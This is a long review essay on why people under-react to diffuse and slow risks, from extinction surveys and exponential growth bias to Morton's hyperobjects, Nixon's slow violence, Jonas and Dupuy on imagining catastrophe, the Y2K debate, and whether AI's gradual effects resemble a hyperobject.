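The philosopher Derek Parfit asked people to compare peace, a war that kills almost everyone, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a bigger difference between the first two, but he thought the difference between the last two was bigger, because only extinction eliminates all future generations. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested his prediction with three outcomes, in which nobody, 80% of people, or everyone dies. Respondents ranked the outcomes, and those who gave the expected order then said whether the step from nobody to 80% or the step from 80% to everyone was worse. The researchers classed those who chose the second step as finding extinction "uniquely bad". The table gives their share in each group.

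| Version of the question | British public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, no further prompt | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Deaths, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Deaths, but survivors' descendants reach a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

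Parfit was right about most people. More respondents found extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras or when the question mentioned the future. Schubert and colleagues conclude from this that respondents focused on the victims and neglected the long term. The sterility version is weaker evidence, because its effect in the US sample narrowly missed statistical significance. The last column covers only 65 people, all of whom named existential risk as their most important cause. The researchers recruited them through effective altruism and existential-risk groups.

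Someone who simply counts the dead should say that the first step is worse, because it kills 80% of humanity and the second kills 20%. The majority's answer should therefore not be treated as scope insensitivity. Respondents differed from Parfit over whether people who might never be born count as victims, and philosophers disagree about that too. The reminder's effect suggests that many people had not thought about future generations, which fits the earlier finding that nobody mentioned them when researchers asked open-ended questions about hazardous sites. But even with the reminder, half of the British respondents and most of the Americans thought the first step was worse.

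Yudkowsky suspects that extinction triggers a different way of thinking, in which people who would never hurt a child wonder whether humanity deserves to survive. In another survey by Schubert and colleagues, 22% of 183 Americans chose "not bad" when they had to say whether human extinction would be bad, which is slight evidence of this thinking. However, most respondents felt strongly that people should prevent extinction.

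People who see a risk of human extinction may still not make preventing it their top priority. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* covers five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but people thought it would have to be around 30% before prevention became society's highest priority. They wanted society to spend far more on prevention, and arguments did little to change how important they thought it was compared with other issues. On this evidence, neither ignorance of the risk nor indifference to it explains why extinction ranks below other problems. The research is still thin, though, and ORI's *The End of the World*, which describes a project begun in May 2025, calls the existing literature "scanty".

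### Fast growth and slow change

*Exponential growth bias* is the tendency to underestimate exponential growth by projecting it as a straight line. A quantity that doubles every six months is four times its original size after one year and 64 times after three. Someone who projects the first year's growth as a straight line will expect the quantity to gain three times its original size each year, and so to reach only 10 times that size after three years. The error is still modest after 18 months, when the true figure is 8 and the projection is 5.5.

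People tend to underestimate exponential growth. In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people the start of a rising series and asked them to continue it. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give figures below a tenth of the correct value, and explaining exponential growth to them did not help. Lammers, Crusius and Gast had more success in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020). In March 2020 they found that Americans saw the spread of the virus as roughly linear. Participants warned about this mistake gave higher estimates and were more willing to support social distancing.

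A straight line can be the better forecast, because real-world growth eventually ends. An epidemic runs out of people to infect. A quantity that doubled every six months for ten years would be more than a million times its original size, and few things can grow that much. Exponential growth bias can explain why people react late while something is still doubling, but it doesn't help predict how long the doubling will continue, which is a large part of what AI forecasters disagree about.

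Slow change causes a different problem, because people compare the present with what they remember. Weber (2010), in *What shapes perceptions of climate change?*, writes that gradual change in average conditions is difficult to detect and track accurately from personal experience. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly named the problem *shifting baselines*. He noticed that each generation of fisheries scientists treated the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal, so nobody saw the whole decline.

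Moore, Obradovich and colleagues measured how quickly people's baseline for normal temperatures shifts in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (2019). They compared more than two billion Twitter posts with local temperatures across the United States. People posted more about the weather when the temperature was unusual for the time of year, but the effect faded if their county had seen similar temperatures in recent years. They seemed to judge temperatures against those of about two to eight years earlier. If the baseline keeps shifting at that speed, temperatures may never seem very unusual this century, even as the climate warms.

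Extreme temperatures still made the language of people's posts more negative, so they had not simply got used to the heat and cold. But posts don't always reflect beliefs. People post about what is new, and someone who says nothing about a third hot summer in a row may be more convinced of climate change than they were after the first. The study is therefore better evidence that salience fades than that perceived risk does. A well-chosen chart can show people the older baseline again. If people adapt to AI in the same way, they will compare each new system with last year's and forget how many decisions humans used to make without AI.

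### Distance and the finite pool of worry

Communicators often assume that climate change seems remote and that people will act once it feels close. This assumption rests partly on construal level theory, which holds that people think about distant events in abstract terms and near ones in concrete terms. Weber used the theory in 2006 to explain the lack of alarm about climate change. On this account, people imagine coastal flooding 30 or 50 years from now only in abstract terms, so it frightens them less than a hurricane due tomorrow.

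The evidence for the theory has since replicated very poorly. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (SIPS, 2025), presented at a conference that year, repeated 20 randomly chosen published studies, and 19 failed to replicate. Its samples were 2.5 times as large as the originals and totalled 6,513 people.

Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute dispute the assumption that people see climate change as distant in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (2023). They point to surveys in which most people already see climate change as happening now and near them, and find no consistent evidence that making it feel closer leads people to act. Telling the public that everyone else sees the problem as remote could discourage people who don't.

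Time may still matter because of hyperbolic discounting. People value a reward much less if they must wait a year for it than if they can have it today, but they hardly distinguish between five years and six. This makes it unattractive to give something up now for a benefit decades away. Weber grants that hyperbolic discounting mostly restates the problem rather than explaining it.

Even someone who feels close to a danger may be preoccupied with other dangers. According to the *finite pool of worry* hypothesis, people have a limited capacity for worry, so worrying more about one risk means worrying less about the rest. Weber's main evidence is an experiment in which Argentine farmers rated several worries from 0 to 10 while planning a season's crops, then planned again with a forecast of bad weather. Their worry about the climate rose and their worry about politics fell, although nothing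 political had changed. Within each round, farmers who worried more about politics also tended to worry less about the climate, with correlations of −0.50 and −0.47.

The hypothesis did poorly in a much larger test, the COVID-19 pandemic. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 for *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (2021). They found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen, and respondents considered it a bigger threat than the virus. Weber herself took part in a later test, Sisco and colleagues' *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses* (2023), which supported a limit on attention but not on worry. If that is right, news of a war or a recession can push AI out of conversation and off the political agenda without making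 anyone think it is safer.

Weber's *single action bias* is another possible reason why worry produces less protection than it should. A worried person takes one step against a risk, feels better and stops. Farmers who worried about global warming in the early 1990s tended to change how they grew crops, change how they sold them, or lobby the government, but hardly ever did more than one. In a later study, farmers who could store grain were less likely to irrigate or to have crop insurance, but farmers who already have one form of protection may simply have less need to pay for another.

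### Neglect or overreaction

Some of these biases can cause too much concern rather than too little. Weber's account of experience predicts too little concern in most years and too much just after a disaster. She suggests that Americans' fear of terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001 reduced their concern about the environment and civil liberties. Wording can also increase fear, as reports of "mad cow disease" frighten people more than reports that use the disease's scientific name.

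Yudkowsky also lists a bias that would make people overestimate the chance of some catastrophes. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second group gave the higher probability, which can't be right, because every case of an invasion followed by a break is also a case of a break. The added detail made the story seem more plausible. Similarly, a detailed account of how an AI system seizes power may strike readers as more probable than the bare claim that one will.

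Individual psychology therefore predicts that people will worry too little about dangers that are slow, statistical or outside their experience, and perhaps too much about those that are recent, vivid or part of a good story. Advanced AI can seem like either kind, depending on whether people are thinking about gradual dependence or a sudden takeover.

The experiments on gambles, birds and refugee camps don't measure how dangerous AI is, so they can't by themselves show whether the public worries too little about it. Yudkowsky warns that knowing a little psychology makes it easy to dismiss people's views on subjects one knows nothing about. He advises anyone who suspects an opponent of bias to look for errors of fact first, and he questions why the psychology should matter if there are none.

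## Hyperobjects, slow violence and catastrophe without an event

Psychologists mostly explain weak responses to diffuse risks by faults in people's judgement. Several scholars in the humanities think the main difficulty lies in the risks themselves and in the forms people have for describing them. Even someone with no biases couldn't observe global warming directly, and a newspaper editor who accepts climate science still has to fill the front page with recent events.

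The literary scholar Timothy Morton made the best-known case for this view in *Hyperobjects* (2013). Morton uses the word for things that are "massively distributed in time and space relative to humans". Global warming is the main example, but others include all the plutonium on Earth, the Florida Everglades and the Solar System. In *Hyperobjects and Creativity*, Morton (2018) recalls that the first example was Styrofoam and that Björk's song "Hyperballad" inspired the word.

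Morton belongs to object-oriented ontology, a philosophical movement whose members hold that objects exist whether or not anyone knows about them, and that no observer ever grasps the whole of one. Morton therefore considers global warming an object, as real as a raindrop. Seguin (2016), in *Nature is What Hurts*, finds this useful because people who think of warming as a process tend to say that nobody can blame it for any particular drought, whereas an object can affect other things. But calling warming an object doesn't show what caused a drought. Climate scientists can estimate how much more likely warming made the drought, which is more informative than a yes or no.

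### The five properties of a hyperobject

Morton gives hyperobjects five properties. Some of the names come from physics, but each has a plain meaning for climate or radiation.

*Viscosity* means that people can't get away from a hyperobject, because it is already in and around them, like the radiation in their bodies or the mercury in their blood. Morton explains in an Arcade post, *Viscosity*, that the more people learn about a hyperobject, the more entangled with it they find they are. Even moving to Mars would not let them escape global warming, since they would have to create a biosphere from scratch and would face the same problem there.

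*Nonlocality* means that nobody can find the whole of a hyperobject in any one place. In late March 2011, after the reactor meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan, radiation in water in Berkeley, California, spiked to 181 times its normal level, according to Morton's essay *Poisoned Ground* (2013). People in Berkeley encountered a local trace of the accident, just as someone caught in a storm encounters a local trace of a changing climate. In a review of *Hyperobjects*, Golby compares people to an ant that knows a dog's hair, smell and saliva but never the whole dog.

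Morton takes the idea of *temporal undulation* from relativity, in which massive objects distort time as well as space. For risk, the main point is that hyperobjects last far longer than a human life. Plutonium has a half-life of about 24,100 years, so nearly 6% of any stock will still exist in 100,000 years, and Morton says that 7% of global warming's effects will still be occurring then. The future also overlaps with the present. In *Just This*, Olcott (2021) imagines walking on California's Santa Monica pier, which rising seas could destroy. The flooding has in a sense already begun, yet a visitor who returns the next day will find people enjoying the sun.

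*Phasing* means that a hyperobject seems to come and go, because people perceive only one slice of it at a time. Morton imagines an apple passing through a two-dimensional world. The inhabitants would see a few dots, then a blob that grew and shrank, then nothing, although the apple had not changed. Heatwaves similarly start and stop while the warming behind them continues.

*Interobjectivity* means that people detect a hyperobject only through the marks it leaves on other things. Morton's example is a dinosaur's footprint in mud, which a person sees 65 million years later as a hole in a rock. Shrinking glaciers, bleached reefs and thermometers all carry marks of global warming but are not global warming itself.

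These properties overlap a good deal. Golby's ant illustrates phasing as well as nonlocality, and interobjectivity mostly adds that people have to infer the whole from its parts. That inference can go wrong. Morton suggests that global warming may have helped cause the 2011 earthquake in Japan by changing ocean temperatures and thus the pressure on the Earth's crust, but gives no evidence for this. If any disaster can count as a mark of the hyperobject, the idea gives people no way to tell a real mark from a coincidence without measurement.

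Weber argued that people have trouble detecting gradual change from personal experience. Morton goes further, holding that no amount of experience would let them see global warming directly, although they can think about it and compute it.

Morton says people picture global warming and mass extinction all too readily, and find it disturbing. They also tend to place the cataclysm in the future, whereas Morton thinks the world has already ended, first in April 1784, when James Watt patented his steam engine, and again in 1945, with the first atomic bombs. "World" here means the idea of a stable background to human life. Morton thinks the belief that the world will end "unless we act now" is one of the strongest obstacles to dealing with ecological problems. The philosophers Günther Anders, Hans Jonas and Jean-Pierre Dupuy recommend almost the opposite, that people deliberately imagine the worst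 in order to prevent it. Morton offers no evidence about how audiences respond to either approach.

### Does the idea explain too much, or discourage action?

A common complaint is that everything is a hyperobject. Morton's own philosophy invites this complaint, since it holds that no object ever shows itself completely. Olcott, who is sympathetic, uses a computer as an example. He can feel the keys, hear them click and think about the circuits, the company that made them and the metal in the case, but none of these is the computer. Morton answers that hyperobjects differ from other objects in degree. A thing is "hyper" only in relation to some observer, and global warming is so large and lasting that it makes obvious a gap between things and their appearances that people overlook in a hammer. This is a fair answer in philosophy, but it limits the word's use in studying risk, because the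 Everglades and the Solar System are hyperobjects too, and calling something a hyperobject does not indicate whether it is dangerous.

The media theorist McKenzie Wark raises a different problem in Public Seminar's *from ooo to poo* (2015). Wark argues that the concept of the hyperobject comes about in three steps:

1. Scientists do the work of producing knowledge about the climate, with satellites, computers, weather stations and internationally agreed standards.
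2. A writer turns their results into a metaphor, the hyperobject.
3. The writer then presents the metaphor as something deeper than the science, and readers lose sight of the work it depends on.

Wark enjoys Morton's writing as poetry, but points out that one needs climate science to understand hyperobjects, not the other way round. One reader replied below the essay that NASA's computers had supplied the data, but people couldn't think clearly about what it described until a literary thinker supplied the concept. Both can be right, because a trend has to be measured scientifically, but a good metaphor may help people think about it.

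The objection most relevant to communication is that hyperobjects make people feel helpless. Morton writes that every position is "wrong" inside a hyperobject: neither driving a hybrid car nor criticising people who drive one will solve the problem. Seguin calls this a kind of quietism, an acceptance that nothing can be done. A review in Society and Space likens reading the second half of the book to being stuck in honey. The reviewer says that Morton asks readers to care for the nonhuman world but gives them few emotional resources to do it. The reviewer suggests borrowing two from the philosopher Hannah Arendt: forgiveness and keeping promises. Davies, in *The uncanniness of climate*, agrees that Morton offers neither control nor worldly hope, but adds that this may be realistic.

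Morton replied in 2018 that hyperobjects are "like titans, not gods", meaning that they are huge but people can defeat and dismantle them. Morton's example is that mealworms can digest Styrofoam, which might otherwise last for hundreds of years. Morton adds that having a word for something gives people some power over it. The reply also argues that hyperobjects are physically huge but "ontologically tiny", because there is one global warming but there are thousands of rainstorms and spring days, each of which is more than an effect of warming. The mealworm example is more convincing, since a large problem often does consist of parts that people can tackle separately. But Morton offers little help in deciding which part to tackle first, and neither Morton nor the critics tested how the idea affects readers' willingness to act.

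### Slow violence

Morton also writes as if everyone stood in the same relation to global warming. In Morton's account, each reader belongs to a species that now acts like the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs. This "we" includes both a subsistence farmer who has never owned a car and the owner of a coal company. Olcott felt this objection himself but defends Morton, saying that the "we" is conjectural and that Morton's real target is one dominant, cosmopolitan outlook that puts humans at the centre. This defence leaves open who caused the damage and who suffers from it.

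The literary scholar Rob Nixon (2011), in *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor*, describes slow violence as "a violence that occurs gradually and out of sight". Its effects are delayed and dispersed, people usually don't regard it as violence, and its main victims are the poor.

One of his cases is the Marshall Islands in the Pacific, where the United States carried out 67 nuclear tests, the last in 1958. The largest explosion equalled about 1,000 Hiroshima bombs. In 1956 the US Atomic Energy Commission called the islands "by far the most contaminated place in the world". The islands became self-governing in 1979, but well into the 1980s women there were still giving birth to babies without heads, eyes or limbs, who lived for only a few hours. The bombs produced both a spectacle and a slow harm. The editors who republished Morton's 2018 essay recall intently watching the bombing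 of Bikini, one of the islands, on television and feeling awe and dread at the mushroom cloud, but they don't mention the islanders.

Nixon blames this neglect partly on the media, which favour events that are sudden, visible and easy to date. Radiation and chemicals do their damage inside cells, and doctors often never diagnose it in poor people. Politicians with two- or four-year terms also get no credit for preventing deaths decades later, so they treat the problem as critical but not urgent. When nobody counts the casualties, it is harder for survivors to win compensation and for campaigners to win new laws.

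In *Slow violence and environmental storytelling*, a Nieman Storyboard essay for journalists, Nixon gives the example of the Niger delta. He writes that the delta had suffered the equivalent of an *Exxon Valdez* oil spill every year for more than half a century. It supplied 11% of America's oil needs, but most Americans would have struggled to find it on a map.

Nixon argues from cases like these and doesn't measure news coverage. Americans heard less about the delta's spills than about one tanker in Alaska, perhaps because the spills were gradual, or perhaps because they happened far from American newsrooms and to people with little power. Europe's heat deaths in 2026 show that harm can be hard to see even in rich countries, since most of those deaths were invisible without statistics. Poverty and distance probably still make harm easier to ignore.

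Nixon's remedy is better storytelling. He admires the biologist Rachel Carson, whose *Silent Spring* (1962) alerted the public to what she called "death by indirection" from the pesticide DDT. He also praises *Gasland*, a documentary about fracturing rock to extract gas, in which residents hold a lighter to their kitchen taps and the water catches fire. The Kenyan campaigner Wangari Maathai compared losing topsoil to losing territory to an invading army, which any country would mobilise to fight.

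All of these make slow harm recognisable, but some can mislead. Nixon calls the burning tap an emotional shortcut. It shows flammable gas, whereas he wants people to notice long-term groundwater contamination and chronic illness. Viewers whose own tap water doesn't burn might conclude that it is safe. Maathai's comparison avoids this problem because it explains why a gradual loss matters without presenting it as sudden.

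### Catastrophe without event

Novelists and film-makers can go further than Carson or Maathai because they can invent an event that has not happened. In *The Future as Catastrophe*, Horn (2018) examines why modern Western culture so often imagines its own end, from Lord Byron and other Romantic writers to the film *12 Monkeys*. Horn, a cultural theorist, thinks today's fears differ from earlier ones because people sense a "catastrophe without event", a disintegration that creeps up on them.

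In a 2019 lecture, Horn contrasted this with the 20th century's fear of sudden and total destruction, for instance by nuclear war. According to a report of the lecture, Salzburger Hochschulwochen's *Kulturtheoretikerin*, the Earth system has proved resilient and adaptable, and Horn sees the catastrophe of climate change in gradual shifts within that very complex system. Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe has a similar form.

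According to Catlin's summary in *Catastrophe Now*, Horn thinks that threats people can barely perceive produce a vague anxiety, which has no concrete event to attach to and grows until it paralyses them. In Horn's view, novels and films can help by giving the anxiety a definite and plausible event, with characters and details that a scientific scenario lacks. This lets people rehearse how they would respond, and if they then take precautions, they may prevent the catastrophe the story predicted.

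Catlin doubts that fiction can do this alone. He argues that Horn's focus on apocalyptic stories repeats the habit Nixon describes, because such stories draw attention away from slow, everyday harm and don't connect an imagined disaster with its causes in present society. He would rather ask for whom life is already catastrophic. Horn's account also has an internal problem, because if the danger has no event, a story that supplies one misdescribes the danger and may lead audiences to wait for an event that won't happen.

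Horn partly answers this in *Tipping Points* (2020), which compares the environmental crisis with the COVID-19 pandemic. At a tipping point, a long, barely perceptible build-up gives way to sudden escalation, so a process can be slow for decades and still produce an event. Stories that end in a collapse would then be misleading only if they left out the build-up.

### AI as a hyperobject

Morton connected hyperobjects with AI nine years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Hyperobjects* describes industrial capitalism as "a primitive artificial intelligence of a sort", because Watt's steam engine could power any other machine and so linked them into a vast system that fed on the people beneath it. Davies thinks that people whose devices constantly collect data about them are in much the same position as people who live with global warming. They know that their actions will have consequences,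 but they can't tell how, when or for whom.

*Challenging the Cosmocracy of Certainty and Engaging the AI Hyperpharmakon* (Braun and Zanotti, 2026) is the fullest application, and it focuses on generative AI. It begins with the Greek alphabet, which broke speech into small standard units that people could store and recombine. Braun and Zanotti argue that this encouraged a Western habit of seeking certainty by dividing the world into fixed pieces. Language models also break text into units, and they predict which unit is likely to come next. Their output is fluent and looks certain, but even the developers can't fully trace how a model arrives at it, so a technology built to reduce uncertainty creates more of it.

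Braun and Zanotti call AI viscous because it is already part of phones, navigation, translation and social media. They call it nonlocal because models draw on texts from everywhere, including text that models wrote. They also call it a *pharmakon*, Greek for both remedy and poison, because the same abilities that help people coordinate and create also make surveillance easier.

Braun and Zanotti mainly criticise regulation that treats AI as a clearly bounded object. The European Union sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, from minimal to unacceptable, and requires human oversight of the high-risk ones. Braun and Zanotti distinguish uncertainty that better information could turn into a calculable risk from radical uncertainty, which nobody can predict or quantify. They argue that regulators treat radical uncertainty as if better information could make it calculable. They also criticise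 the United Nations report *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) for presenting AI as a single global challenge, which they say obscures the economic and political interests behind it.

They would keep regulation but build it around "sandboxes", controlled settings in which developers and regulators test a system and adjust the rules as they learn. Standards would stay open to revision, citizens could contest them, and regulators would have procedures for withdrawal. They see the written constitution that the AI company Anthropic uses to train its Claude models as a step in this direction, but object that the company largely chose the principles itself. They want different groups of citizens to ratify such documents, preferably after discussing them face to face.

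These proposals are sensible, but they don't depend on AI being a hyperobject. A sandbox needs a particular system to test, and a regulator can withdraw only something that has an owner and a name. EU law, which Braun and Zanotti criticise, already requires every member state to run at least one sandbox, as they acknowledge. The law also doesn't treat AI as one thing, since its risk levels depend largely on what people use a system for. Braun and Zanotti open by complaining that people talk about AI as a single force beyond anyone's understanding, without naming the actors or distinguishing the technologies. Calling AI a hyperobject risks doing the same, even though they confine their analysis to generative AI.

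The table compares AI with each of Morton's properties.

| Property | Where AI fits | Where AI doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Viscosity | People meet AI at work, in public services and on their phones, often without choosing it | A company can switch a model off, but nobody can switch off the plutonium in the soil |
| Nonlocality | One model can affect people in many countries, and no user sees the combined effect | Models run in data centres, which have addresses, owners and electricity bills |
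| Temporal undulation | Old texts shape new models, and social effects may take decades | Models have release dates, and developers often replace them within a year or so |
| Phasing | Attention rises with launches and scandals, while use spreads in between | Companies can log use continuously, so outsiders see gaps mainly because they lack the records |
| Interobjectivity | The public learns about AI from its traces, such as a refused loan | Developers can run tests on the system itself, although they understand its workings only in part |

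Each entry in the last column is about a particular system or company, while most in the middle column are about the combined effect of many systems on society. Identifiable people design, train and choose to release a language model, whereas global warming is a by-product of things people did for other reasons. The gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe is much more like warming, because it would emerge from millions of separate decisions to rely on AI. The idea of a hyperobject therefore suits that scenario fairly well, but it suits a sudden takeover by one system badly, because a takeover would have a place, a date and probably a developer.

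Braun and Zanotti would answer that knowing who made a system doesn't make it understandable, since its makers don't fully understand it either. That is true, but people can hold a company responsible for a product without fully understanding it, as they do with medicines whose mechanism is unclear. A communicator who calls AI a hyperobject without naming its makers repeats the fault that critics find in Morton's "we".

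Wark's argument about science also applies to AI. Global warming became visible only after decades of work on instruments and common standards. The gradual effects of AI may be hard to see partly because nobody has yet done similar work to measure human influence.

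## The argument for deliberately imagining the worst

Better measurement would make gradual harms easier to see, but people can know the figures and still feel no alarm. The philosophers Günther Anders, Hans Jonas and Jean-Pierre Dupuy argue that people should therefore deliberately imagine the worst outcomes, and that they should fear a threat to all of humanity more than they naturally do.

### Anders and the limits of imagination

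Anders (1902–1992) was a German Jewish philosopher who wrote about the atomic bomb. He argued that people can now cause effects far larger than they can imagine or feel, and called this the *Promethean gap*, after the Titan who gave humans fire in Greek myth. In 1956 he remarked that people can bomb hundreds of thousands but cannot sufficiently mourn them (quoted in Dawsey 2026). He did not attribute this to wickedness, and wrote in his "Commandments in the Atomic Age" (excerpted on the website Aphelis) that even those who control the weapons don't know what they are doing.

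According to Compact's *Gunther Anders the Philosopher at the End of the World*, people grasp the enormity of killing one person in cold blood, but they freeze at the thought of a hundred thousand deaths and fall back on calculation. Claude Eatherly, with whom Anders later corresponded for years, felt no more unease about helping to drop the bomb on Hiroshima than about any other task.

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues described a similar numbing, but in the war experiment they cited, it almost disappeared when people saw the number of deaths per day. This suggests that the limit is not fixed, which mildly supports Anders's view that people could train their imaginations, but it doesn't show that practice would raise the limit.

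*A colonial lack of imagination* (Stolz, 2024) recounts that Anders wanted people to stretch their imaginations until they could picture the effects of what they made and did. He also wanted them to have the courage to be afraid and to spread the fear. He wrote, "Frighten thy neighbor as thyself" (quoted in *Welcome to the Anderscene*, The Brooklyn Rail, 2024). *Technological Totalitarianism* (Political Theology Network) applies this gap between what people do and what they can imagine to AI, and adds that the greater a technology's effects are, the less people can understand what those effects mean.

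### Jonas's heuristics of fear

Jonas, who studied with Anders at Marburg, thought that technology had made traditional ethics inadequate. In a 1972 lecture included in *Philosophical Essays*, he argued that earlier moral codes dealt with actions whose effects were close in time and space, whereas technology now affects the whole planet and the distant future. Fear can protect people from dangers that will reach them soon, but it fails with remote ones, partly because they start small and look innocent at first.

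In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, Hans Jonas argued that people have a duty to work out what their actions may do to future generations, and a further duty to let themselves feel the appropriate fear. *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014) explains how the fear is supposed to help. A heuristic is a means of discovery, and Jonas thought people discover what they value by imagining its loss: "We know much sooner what we do not want than what we want." For example, someone who recoils from the idea of biologically redesigned humans learns which human qualities they want to preserve.

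Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a "strong" normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, interprets the duty to be afraid as a duty to exercise the imagination. People can at least attempt this, even though nobody can feel fear on command. For example, a driver who once narrowly avoided a crash can deliberately recall it when approaching the same junction. Aristotle advised lawgivers to make distant dangers seem close so that citizens would stay on guard, and Jonas asks citizens to do this for themselves.

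The heuristics of fear leads to the rule that a prediction of disaster should outweigh a prediction of success when humanity's whole future is at stake. An ordinary cost–benefit analysis multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, so a large enough benefit can justify a small enough chance of catastrophe. Jonas excludes humanity's survival from this calculation, holding that no benefit entitles anyone to gamble with it or with what he calls the essence of humanity.

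Jonas was particularly concerned with diffuse risks. He thought governments could mostly avoid nuclear war, because everyone readily fears violent death. He worried more about what he called "the apocalypse of the 'too much'", in which growing production, consumption and population gradually exhaust the planet.

His claim that only strong emotion can overcome apathy about the future is open to doubt. Ferguson observes that it starts to sound like an empirical claim made without empirical research. The doubts that Van Valkengoed and colleagues raised about making climate change feel closer apply here too, and arguments can also persuade people to take future generations into account.

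### Dupuy's enlightened doomsaying

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy thinks that the main obstacle is disbelief. He calls his remedy *enlightened doomsaying* and set it out in a 2002 book that appeared in English as *How to Think About Catastrophe* (2022). A shorter essay, *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, contains the main argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. People can know that a catastrophe is coming without believing it. Scientists had publicised the dangers of global warming for more than a quarter of a century, with little effect.
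2. More research will not solve this, because people lack belief, not knowledge. Dupuy therefore criticises the precautionary principle, which he takes to blame inaction on scientific uncertainty.
3. People usually picture the future as a tree of branching paths, and prevention as taking a path that avoids the disaster. On this picture the disaster is only a possibility, which is easy to disregard.
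4. They should instead regard the future as being as fixed as the past, and imagine looking back on the catastrophe after it has happened.
5. What happens depends on what people do now, and what they do now depends on the future they expect. Forecast and reaction therefore form a loop, and a forecast is correct only if it still holds after people have reacted to it.
6. Once the catastrophe seems real to people, they act to prevent it.

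To support the first step, Dupuy cites the writer and Auschwitz survivor Primo Levi, who asked why many European Jews had refused until the very end to believe in the extermination. Levi answered with an old German saying that morally impossible things cannot exist. The case is powerful, but it doesn't establish that disbelief explains inaction on slower dangers. The surveys in *Beliefs about the end of humanity* suggest that people may sincerely believe extinction is possible and still care more about other problems.

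The model for the later steps is a parable by Anders. Noah is tired of announcing a flood that nobody takes seriously, so he dresses as a mourner and tells a curious crowd that many people have died. When they ask who died and when, he answers that they themselves did, tomorrow. That evening a carpenter comes to his workshop and offers to help him build an ark, "so that it may become false".

The sixth step of the argument is a problem because if people prevent the catastrophe, the forecast was false. Worse, if the future is fixed, anything that never happens was never possible, so there was nothing to prevent. The ordinary picture of a branching future avoids this problem, because a warning then describes only what would happen if nobody acted. For example, drivers who hear on the radio that a road is congested may choose another route, and people don't consider the report dishonest if the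 jam then clears.

Dupuy argues that an event becomes necessary only when it occurs. Oedipus kills his father after a chance meeting at a crossroads, yet in retrospect the killing seems fated. Dupuy thinks people should see a future catastrophe in the same way, as both necessary and improbable. The Philosophical Salon summarises the practical advice as accepting the catastrophe as destiny and then acting to undo that destiny.

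This describes how people often feel about tragedies, but it doesn't remove the contradiction. If the catastrophe may not happen, the future isn't fixed, and people have less reason to treat the catastrophe as real.

A forecast stated as a probability can remain correct after people react to it, without any unusual theory of time. Suppose a disaster has a 90% chance of happening if nobody expects it, and each extra 10 percentage points in the forecast prompts enough precautions to lower the true chance by 8 points. A forecast of 90% would reduce the chance to 18%, while a forecast of 18% would leave it at about 76%. Only a forecast of 50% remains correct after people have heard it (0.9 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5). But a 50% forecast does not present the catastrophe as fated, and Dupuy wanted people to treat it as fated because he thought they would not otherwise believe in it.

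### The year-2000 computer fault

Dupuy notes that when people warn of a disaster, nobody thanks them if it happens, and others mock them if it doesn't. He quotes Jonas's reply that it would be "the height of injustice" to deride alarmists because things turned out well, when their warning may be the reason.

The best-known example is the year-2000 fault, or Y2K. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. Experts predicted failures in systems ranging from payrolls to lifts. Governments and companies spent heavily on repairs, and very little went wrong.

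The official American view was that the repairs had worked. In *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the U.S. Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem estimated that the United States had spent $100 billion and judged the expense necessary. It listed faults, including delayed Medicare payments and a degraded spy satellite system, and noted that companies and countries had no incentive to report other faults. But it admitted that the low level of disruption abroad was "somewhat surprising".

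The economist John Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, argues that most of the money, perhaps as much as $500 billion worldwide, went to waste. His main evidence is what happened to those who did little:

- Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and the country repaired only its critical systems. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy for five weeks around the new year, but it had no serious failures.
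- Many small businesses and schools had made no repairs, and they reported few problems if any.
- Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, some of them poorly prepared, and no critical system failed. The consultancy Gartner had expected 35% of all failures to occur that year.

Quiggin thinks that most organisations could have waited and fixed faults as they appeared, apart from a few systems that had to run continuously.

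Defenders of the repairs reply that the comparison is unfair. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) says that large companies in Italy and Spain did prepare, that late starters learned from those who had paid for repairs earlier, and that small firms had simpler systems and could write invoices by hand. Quiggin answers that if countries could rely on others' work, Australia should have done the same. He also doubts that copying would have been enough if, as the experts had said, engineers needed to check vast numbers of individual devices.

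The strongest evidence of exaggeration comes from the Senate committee itself. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2–3% of the chips embedded in equipment would fail. Tests late in 1999 put the figure at 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. That suggests the danger from chips had been small all along, though the warning was probably right about some other systems, perhaps including old financial software.

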